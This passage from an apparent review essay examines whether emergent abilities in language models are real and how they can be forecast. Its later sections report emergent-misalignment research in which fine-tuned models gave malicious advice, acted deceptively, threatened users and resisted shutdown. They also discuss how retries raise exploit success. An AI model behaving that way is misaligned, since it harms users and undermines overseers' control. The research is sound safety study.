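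For other families of models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. An automatic measure of jumpiness flagged at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, because these two metrics would account for many of the jumps anyway if they also score most of the tasks. LaMDA provides stronger evidence. Its outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them with the Brier score, and several of its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

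Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they were scored on getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

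The public version of the claim went further than the paper. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and says it does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The congressional committee's statement that emergent abilities had been "debunked" was therefore closer to the press coverage than to the evidence.

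*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) later extended the argument from tokens to steps of reasoning. The researchers wrote two sets of 50 questions that combine Korean customs with simple calculation. In one set, a model might have to work out someone's zodiac sign from the forms of address in a conversation, which takes up to seven steps. Models trained with fewer than about 2·10²⁵ operations solved almost nothing, and above that point scores rose sharply. For each step, the researchers fitted a straight line to the smaller models' results and used it to predict those of the five best models. The predictions held for every intermediate step and failed only at the last. Since the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, the researchers concluded that the jump came from accumulated errors rather than a new ability.

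The explanation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't quite fit it. If errors accumulate, each additional step should bend the curve a little more, so it is odd that the straight lines fit the data until the very end. The test is also small. A model that solves 2% of such questions on average would score zero on a set of 50 more than a third of the time.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

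If the choice of metric explained every jump, a continuous metric would remove them all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

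Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. Consider a model that knows nothing and always gives option A a probability of 100%. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, its average Brier score is 1.5. Another model that also knows nothing, but gives every option 25%, scores

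$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3\,(0-0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the questions. Du and colleagues think the same objection applies to the LaMDA results, where they estimate that only the largest model beat random guessing. Their estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

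This is the best direct reply to the mirage argument, though it covers less than its conclusion suggests. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems, where several steps have to go right and the p^L explanation is most natural. They also found that scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than leaping, although a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve would still have missed the rise. But they chose the value of 2.2 by looking at the finished curves, and they warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text. A developer could therefore use the threshold to anticipate its next model trained on the same data, but other developers, who train on different text, could not rely on it.

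### One training run is one draw

Both sides of the debate usually plotted one model at each size. But a number called the seed determines a model's random starting values and the order of its training data, so a different seed can give a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds at each size to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the distribution of results had two peaks, because some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between.

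As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful networks and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. A jump between two individual models can therefore come from a distribution that is changing smoothly.

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of three sizes, and the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% from smallest to largest. There is a 64% chance that the developer will see a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump is equally likely to appear at the middle size or the largest, and the developer could easily mistake the size where it appears for the scale at which the ability becomes possible.

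The two peaks did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because the networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. Success did appear abruptly at a minimum size, below which no network succeeded. Some succeeded once they had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, but most succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum.

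Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with a finished model of half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, their scores split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored at roughly the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%.

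The lower group in this experiment had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which suggests that some jumps on MMLU reflect learning the format as well as the subject matter. Resetting a few layers also introduces much less randomness than training from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites an experiment with complete training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages whatever the seed, though some runs differed substantially. Seeds are therefore one source of apparent jumps, but nobody knows how much they contribute in the biggest models.

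### Sudden changes within a single run

Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids the problem of comparing separately trained models. According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also found that continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and the networks' internal structure can change sharply during a single run.

In one of their examples, researchers measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. The difference changed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when the network formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. The total loss showed only a small bump. In another experiment, researchers grouped training examples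 whose losses fell together and found concepts that the model had learned abruptly, with no abrupt change visible in the total loss.

A smooth total is therefore weak evidence against sudden changes in individual skills, because a model that learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times still improves gradually on average. Gradual changes can also combine to produce a sudden one. In one controlled experiment that the survey describes, many attention heads gradually developed copying behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp change. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* proposes the same test as Krakauer and colleagues, which is to look for a mechanism inside the network that produces the ability. Wei's list had grown to 137 emergent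 abilities, and nobody has looked for such a mechanism for most of them.

Some of the evidence for transitions within a run is open to the original objection. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a distinct transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The transition is not apparent in the loss but is visible in measures such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words. But a word is correctly spelled only if every letter is right, so steady progress on letters could produce a sharp rise in correct words, as p^L predicts.

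### When the all-or-nothing score is the right one

A jump that disappears under a smoother metric may still matter. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people care about, and for some harms only complete success matters. For example, an exploit that gets past nine of ten defences does not give an attacker control of the computer. The count of working Firefox exploits for Claude Mythos Preview is this kind of all-or-nothing score.

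Suppose, for illustration, that a working exploit takes ten independent steps. If a model's success rate on each step rose from 59% to 93%, its success rate on the whole exploit would rise from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2. Progress on the individual steps would look ordinary, while the model would produce working exploits a hundred times as often. Both measures are accurate, but the second is the one to use for judging the danger to people whose computers are at risk.

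The people using the model also affect the result. If they can easily check whether an attempt worked, they can keep trying until one does. With p = 0.5 and ten steps, a single attempt succeeds about 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 independent attempts have about a 62% chance of at least one success. A model that scores zero on a 100-item test may therefore still be useful to a patient attacker. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to three times, the success rate per step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 26%. An expert who does some of the steps has a similar effect. At p = 0.7, a model that has to do only five of the ten steps succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 3% if it has to do all ten.

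For other harms, partial success is enough. A fraudster who sends a million messages profits even if very few recipients believe them, and slightly more persuasive messages bring in slightly more money. An all-or-nothing test, such as whether a message fools every member of a panel, would show a jump even though the harm grows gradually. The evaluator has to choose a metric based on how the harm would come about.

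### Smoothness discovered afterwards

When researchers replot old results and find a smooth curve, they show that someone could have foreseen the ability, not that anyone did. Wei and colleagues could see the loss falling on their six tasks but could not tell when accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how the two are related, but only after the large models' scores were known. A smooth measure removes the surprise only for people who chose it beforehand and used it to make a prediction.

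The choice of measure can determine whether Ana's forecast is too low or too high. If each sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently, the smaller models' scores of 1% and 8% correspond to getting 22% and 43% of the digits right. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% at about 100 billion parameters, so Ana would have expected the 175-billion-parameter model to get nearly every sum right. The actual score of 80% was far above Ana's original forecast but would have fallen short of this one, although both use the same information and method.

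Anyone who can choose the metric after seeing the results can therefore usually decide whether progress looks sudden. A developer who wants to avoid a flag can look for a measure on which progress was steady, and a critic can look for one on which it was abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results for about ten families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although they say a million, and a few would show a jump by chance alone.

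### Metric, pass mark, items and spacing

Before testing, an evaluator who wants a jump to mean something should write down how the results will be measured. For a harm that requires complete success, the main metric should be complete success, with a stated number of attempts and a stated amount of human help. Recording the success rate on each step also gives a forecaster something to extrapolate while the main score is still zero. The evaluator should separate results for easy and hard questions because, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, opposite trends on the two can make overall performance look stagnant.

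The pass mark is the score at which the evaluator will say that a model has the ability. Wei and colleagues had two team members sort 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye, and conceded that "near-random" was a subjective standard. Chance sets a lower limit on the mark. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will get 33 or more right about one time in twenty, so a mark of 30 would be too low. Above that limit, the mark should depend on what the ability would allow someone to do. If an attacker can easily retry an exploit, one success in a hundred may be too many.

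The pass mark determines how many questions a test needs. If a model fails every one of n independent questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator therefore needs about 300 questions with no successes. With 50 questions and no successes, the evaluator can show only that the rate is below about 6%.

The spacing of the models determines how sudden an improvement can look. Schaeffer and colleagues had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. In the ten-token example, an evaluator who tested only the models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 would see accuracy go from almost zero to 60% and learn nothing about what happened in between. Checkpoints can fill such gaps without training more models. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens, so they could tell a change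 in slope from a sudden jump.

A developer can usually afford to train the largest model only once. Training small models several times with different seeds would at least show whether their results fall into two groups. If they do, the forecast for the large model should give both the chance that it acquires the ability and its expected score if it does. A forecast of 45% would be misleading if the model will almost certainly score either zero or 90%.

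## Forecasting an ability before the model is trained or finished

Once an evaluator has chosen a metric and a pass mark, a forecaster needs to record a baseline forecast, which is a dated prediction of the score, with probabilities, made before anyone knows the result. Without one, nobody can measure how far the result departed from expectations, and people may call an ability unforeseen only because they don't remember anyone predicting it. Technical forecasts start from existing models, such as smaller models, other developers' models, or early checkpoints of the model in question.

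### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The best-established forecasts concern loss. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the loss of a larger one. Its usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from the small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data increase. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

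In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted the predictability of a model's loss with the unpredictability of its specific abilities. Each task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on one task can change quickly while average performance changes slowly. Similarly, daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. In one example, Google models wrote short programs, and the share that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues thought that predictable loss made the problem worse because it made large models a safer investment, which gave developers a reason to keep building systems whose specific abilities they could not anticipate.

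The Marin community's Delphi project shows the same contrast in a single model. Marin trained a series of models of increasing size with one recipe and registered a forecast of the largest one's loss in advance. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page on one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the large run. Forecasting the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, was much harder. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the smaller models' scores and got a forecast 13 percentage points below the actual 25.9%. Adding models with up to a tenth of the large model's compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

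Even for loss, the accuracy of a forecast depends on how many experiments the forecaster runs and which method they use. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter settings they tried at each size. (Hyperparameters are choices that developers make before training, such as how strongly each example adjusts the parameters.) With four settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, one was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of Delphi's seven largest runs, all based on the same 81 smaller ones. The usual formula missed by 0.149 nats on average (nats are the units of loss when the logarithms are natural) and a machine-learning method by 0.0093, so two observers with the same information could differ sixteenfold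 in their average error.

### Extrapolating scores from smaller models

Many forecasters go from compute to loss and then from loss to a test score, but errors in the two steps can add up. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle step. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a curve that relates accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

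$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored zero. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used in the fit. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast many abilities over a modest distance. However, Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because low scores were too noisy. For GPT-3 addition, if compute grows in proportion to model size, a curve of this form through 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion reaches about 72% at 175 billion. That is much closer to the actual 80% than Ana's 32% or Ben's 99%. But if the smaller model had scored 2% instead of 1%, the forecast would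 have been 56%. Under the five-point rule, the forecaster would have had to discard that model's score, leaving only one point, which is too few to fit a curve.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. A task counted as predictable if the results closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a more flexible curve might predict some of the other 28. All three researchers later helped build a more flexible forecaster, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It is a neural network trained on the records of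 publicly available models, and its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. Its errors on a few tasks could still be large, and those would matter most to an evaluator looking for surprises.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that a trend can depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models got better and then worse as their loss fell, while another group's improved steadily. The groups used some of the same training data, but their model designs and question formats differed, and one offered fewer answer choices. A forecast therefore applies only to the test as the forecaster specified it. If the evaluator changes the format, that change alone may explain why the forecast was wrong.

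### When every smaller model scores near zero

For an ability that smaller models lack, there is no trend in the scores to extend. One way round this is to make the test easier by a known amount. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. Small models that almost never solved the original problems solved some of the easier versions, and accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling that they added, their formula is

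$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where C is now the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the share of the solution revealed, and the three β's are numbers fitted to the data. Hints and scale are thus interchangeable at a fixed rate. Suppose that revealing half the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. A small model's score with that hint would then be a forecast of what a model with a hundred times its compute would score without one.

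Across five families of models and three mathematics and science tests, the hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the ordinary method's worst failure, a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on competition mathematics for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points. A score of 12% would thus have greatly surprised a forecaster who used the ordinary method, but not one who tested the same small models and used the hints.

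The method needs problems with verified, readable solutions, and for a dangerous ability that might mean a record of a successful attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of such a record and letting the model finish the task, but they did not test this. Their best results on the Delphi models used a stronger model as a source of hints, and also depended on training several copies of most model sizes with different seeds. With one seed per size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

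Another way is to train the smaller models on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this extra training, called fine-tuning, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move its appearance further. They fitted the relationship

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where E(D) is the pre-training loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are fitted numbers. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a tester would put in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

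Snell and colleagues predicted this point to within 0.1 nats on all four of their tests, using only checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model. When they withheld later checkpoints to test how early they could predict it, they managed at most 4.3 times the compute in advance on MMLU and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. For abilities that smaller models already show, they cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance, made 1,000 times the compute in advance. The largest GPT-3 model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a forecast that reached only four times ahead would not have covered that difference.

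Snell and colleagues also chose four abilities that they knew larger models had acquired. Their results show that the method can predict when an ability will appear, but not how often it would predict one that never appears. They made one forecast without knowing the answer, that models of the LLaMA 2 type would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast without training a model of that type and size.

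### Evidence from other developers' models

A forecaster who cannot train a series of models can use the published scores of many existing ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one such method, "observational scaling laws", which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They condensed each model's scores on several standard benchmarks into a few numbers, which they treated as measures of general capability. They then fitted a logistic curve to predict scores on another task from these numbers. Developers differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, but the method assumes that models with the same capability get the same score on the task, whatever family they belong to. The method predicted scores on complex tasks, including some from Wei's list of emergent abilities, better than curves based on compute or model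 size alone.

Released models are less comparable than this assumes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test tasks can make scores look more predictable and mix the effects of scale with those of time. It also says that later models may do better partly because of what developers added after pre-training. A forecaster who attributes the whole improvement to scale will be wrong about the next model if its post-training differs.

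Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using benchmark scores to forecast harm more directly. They measure uplift, which is people's performance on a harmful task with a model's help divided by their performance without it. Because experiments with human participants take months, they suggest using older models' benchmark scores and measured uplift to fit a regression that predicts uplift for new models. Researchers would then run new experiments when the predicted uplift is high. This is only a proposal, and there are so far few uplift studies to fit the regression to.

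### A precursor inside the training run

Forecasters can also wait until training has begun and extend the curve of the run's scores, but this is difficult. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that no forecaster, including current language models, consistently did better than assuming the latest score would not change. A better clue may be a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before an ability appears.

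*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested a precursor of induction heads, the copying components that form abruptly during training. Induction heads depend on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position. An induction head uses this record to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models differed only in their random seed. Howe counted the ability as present when repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 nats in two successive tests, a threshold the models met between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The models acquired the ability in nearly the same order as their alarms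 went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point.

An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation to three decimals, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, but concluded that this was a mistake because a forecast also has to come early.

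The gain in precision was limited, because someone who guessed step 6,525 for every run would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set intervals about 300 steps wide, and these contained the correct step in all of the other 15. Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to models with new configurations. The rule was right in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in nine out of ten with a new version of the language.

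Howe also trained models that could not develop the ability, to test whether the alarm would go off anyway. Ten trained on text without repetition, so they could not learn induction from it, and five had only one layer, too few for an induction head. None of the 15 set off the alarm. Howe then changed the language so that knowing the previous token helped a model predict the next one even without repetition. This made previous-token heads useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

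Howe had predicted this failure and had planned to fix it by sounding the alarm only if the model also showed a slight advantage on repeated text in the same test. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability could form, the signal perfectly ranked the runs by when the ability appeared, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. But seeing no false alarms in only ten blocked runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

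The delay of about 975 steps also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, the delay more than doubled. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time the model took to acquire the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a multiple of the alarm's step number. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the new rule predicts that the model will acquire the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule's predictions were right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before, but the interval is much wider than the original 300 steps.

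These forecasts are unusually careful, with recorded predictions, intervals and cases where the right answer was "never". But they cover only one ability, whose mechanism researchers already knew, in very small models. Howe found that the precursor also came first in three families of public models, but these had too few saved checkpoints to test the timing in individual runs. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows a precursor, and a developer that trains one enormous model has no blocked copies with which to measure false alarms. Changing the training method can also make monitors less useful. In Howe's earlier experiments with 466 runs of other small networks, the monitors that best avoided false alarms under familiar conditions no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed.

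### Rare behaviour after release

A finished model can still surprise its developer because users try far more inputs than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such behaviour from a small test. For each input they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful output, which may be well above zero even if no harmful output appears in the test. They converted it to a score

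$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare scores that high were. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst input in a much larger sample.

Suppose that the worst of 100 inputs has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line in ψ, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in inputs:

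| Number of inputs | Chance that the worst input produces the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 inputs once would probably not see the behaviour, although it would be easy to produce at the scale of real use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct probability. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low, an error that would give a developer false confidence. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not test what happens when attackers adapt or users find new applications.

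Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness. If one input in a hundred million is of an especially risky kind, a test with a million inputs will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the common inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated their requests for each substance with a single instruction to another model. Real prompts are more varied, which may explain why the method did worse on them.

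No formula can recover information missing from the sample, so Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained models to make their worst behaviour easier to extrapolate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, though they built both around a known kind of rare input.

OpenAI has tried to make the sample itself more realistic. Its researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the model's reply and have the new model write another. They then count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations and tested four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their estimates before looking at data from real use, so these were true forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before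 Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the estimates with two simpler ones, the previous model's rates and results on deliberately challenging prompts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by more than half, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than one of the simpler estimates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and closer than the other in all four.

However, people ask a model for what they think it can do, so conversations with an old model may contain few requests that would reveal a new ability. Outside evaluators are also unlikely to be able to make such forecasts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually cannot share private conversations.

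### Abilities that nobody has named

A forecaster must decide what to look for before using any of these methods. Extrapolation requires a test, hints require solutions, fine-tuning requires practice examples, and Howe's alarm requires a known mechanism. If nobody has named an ability, forecasters have no scores to extrapolate.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that language models accept any text, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to enter the right input. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any subject. The game's makers had adapted the model for one purpose but had in effect given the public access to everything it could do. Even a perfect forecast of how well it would tell fantasy stories would not have revealed what else the model could do.

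A warning signal that wasn't tied to a particular task would help. Howe tested one that needed no labelled examples of the task, and at first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with new runs, it raised false alarms where the ability was blocked, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting deliberate changes to the training method. OpenAI's researchers can search simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, but only once a model exists to write them.

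Forecasters can also describe abilities more broadly. Almost any informed person could have predicted that the next model would be "better at attacking computers", which covers many techniques that nobody has listed. But a forecast that vague is hard to get wrong. To be surprised by the size of an improvement, the forecaster must have predicted a score on a particular test.

"Unforeseen" can therefore describe three different situations. Perhaps someone made a prediction and it was wrong, which is evidence that people understood the model less well than they thought. Perhaps nobody made a prediction although they had the means to, which is evidence about how much effort went into forecasting. Or perhaps nobody had thought of the ability, in which case a better forecasting formula would not have helped. The exploits that Claude Mythos Preview wrote for Firefox are closest to the second situation,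 because the ability already had a name and a test, but Anthropic had described the previous model without forecasting what the next one could do. Anyone who had tried to forecast the ability would have had to work from scores near zero, where ordinary extrapolation is least reliable.

An evaluator who counts every ability without a forecast as a surprise will flag most of what a new model can do, because nobody forecasts most abilities. But if such abilities never count as surprises, a developer can avoid surprises by making no forecasts.

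## Recording what experts and AI models expect

An evaluator can ask people or an AI model to forecast behavior that no scaling law predicts, such as whether a model trained to write flawed code will also start giving malicious advice. But these forecasts work as a baseline only if they are usually right, because a forecaster who is wrong half the time will be surprised half the time, whatever the model can do.

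### A result that seemed obvious afterwards

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

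The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Betley on how the team came across the effect. They had trained the models for an earlier project on whether language models can describe their own learned behaviour, and noticed that these models gave themselves low scores for alignment with human values. They then tested the models and found that the low scores were accurate.

After the announcement, several people on Twitter said they had expected it all along, and they may well have believed this. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They have to reconstruct their earlier beliefs, and what they have learned since affects the reconstruction. A developer could therefore sincerely say that an ability was foreseen when it was not.

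Evans could answer these people because the team had surveyed researchers before releasing the paper. The researchers, who did not know the results, judged how surprising each finding would be on a long list that mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives. In its announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the team said researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study of the effect, treats the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

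Mixing in the alternatives was a good precaution, because it kept respondents from guessing which results were real and would have exposed anyone who called everything surprising. But a surprise rating doesn't show how likely the respondent thought the result was. Someone who gave it a 20% chance and someone who gave it 1% might both have called it highly surprising, though only the second would have been badly wrong.

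Colin Fraser, one of the commentators quoted in the blog post, had made a prediction, but only that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That prediction would have been equally correct if the model had developed a harmless preference, such as a strong interest in gardening. Fraser still admitted to being surprised by the result.

### Guessing what training data will do

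One survey about one experiment cannot show how well researchers predict such effects in general. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. An auditor, either a person or an AI model, reads a set of about 150 training examples and predicts what side effect the set will have on a model trained on it. The effect counts as surprising if the prediction is wrong.

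Their collection contains 6,575 such datasets, each of which made a small language model show one of eight behaviours more often. The behaviours include threatening the user, resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. The link between the data and the effect can be very hard to see. In one dataset, the first few examples are questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain carrying the one in addition. A model trained on it told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home".

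Ye and colleagues scored each dataset by asking three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to pick its effect from the list of eight. All three were wrong on 20% of the datasets. The task was much harder without a list. Even with four guesses per dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 fully matched the real effect only 19% of the time.

To compare these scores with human judgment, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, mostly PhD students, and chose 64 datasets that ranged from easy to hard for the AI auditors. Each researcher read nine datasets and picked an effect from the list for each one. One of the nine was an attention check that openly displayed the behaviour. Four people failed it, which left 21 researchers and 168 predictions. They took a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

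### When most of the answers are right

The study originally counted an answer as correct only if it named the behaviour for which Ye and colleagues had selected the dataset. The researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Ye and colleagues then retrained models on the 64 datasets and tested them for all eight behaviours. Every dataset caused at least one other behaviour on the list, and a researcher who correctly predicted one of these had received no credit.

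Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the study, counting any behaviour that the dataset caused as a correct answer. This raised everyone's accuracy, including a random guesser's, who would now be right about half the time. The last row of the table is an addition, calculated from their figures, and shows the accuracy of someone who gives the same answer to every question.

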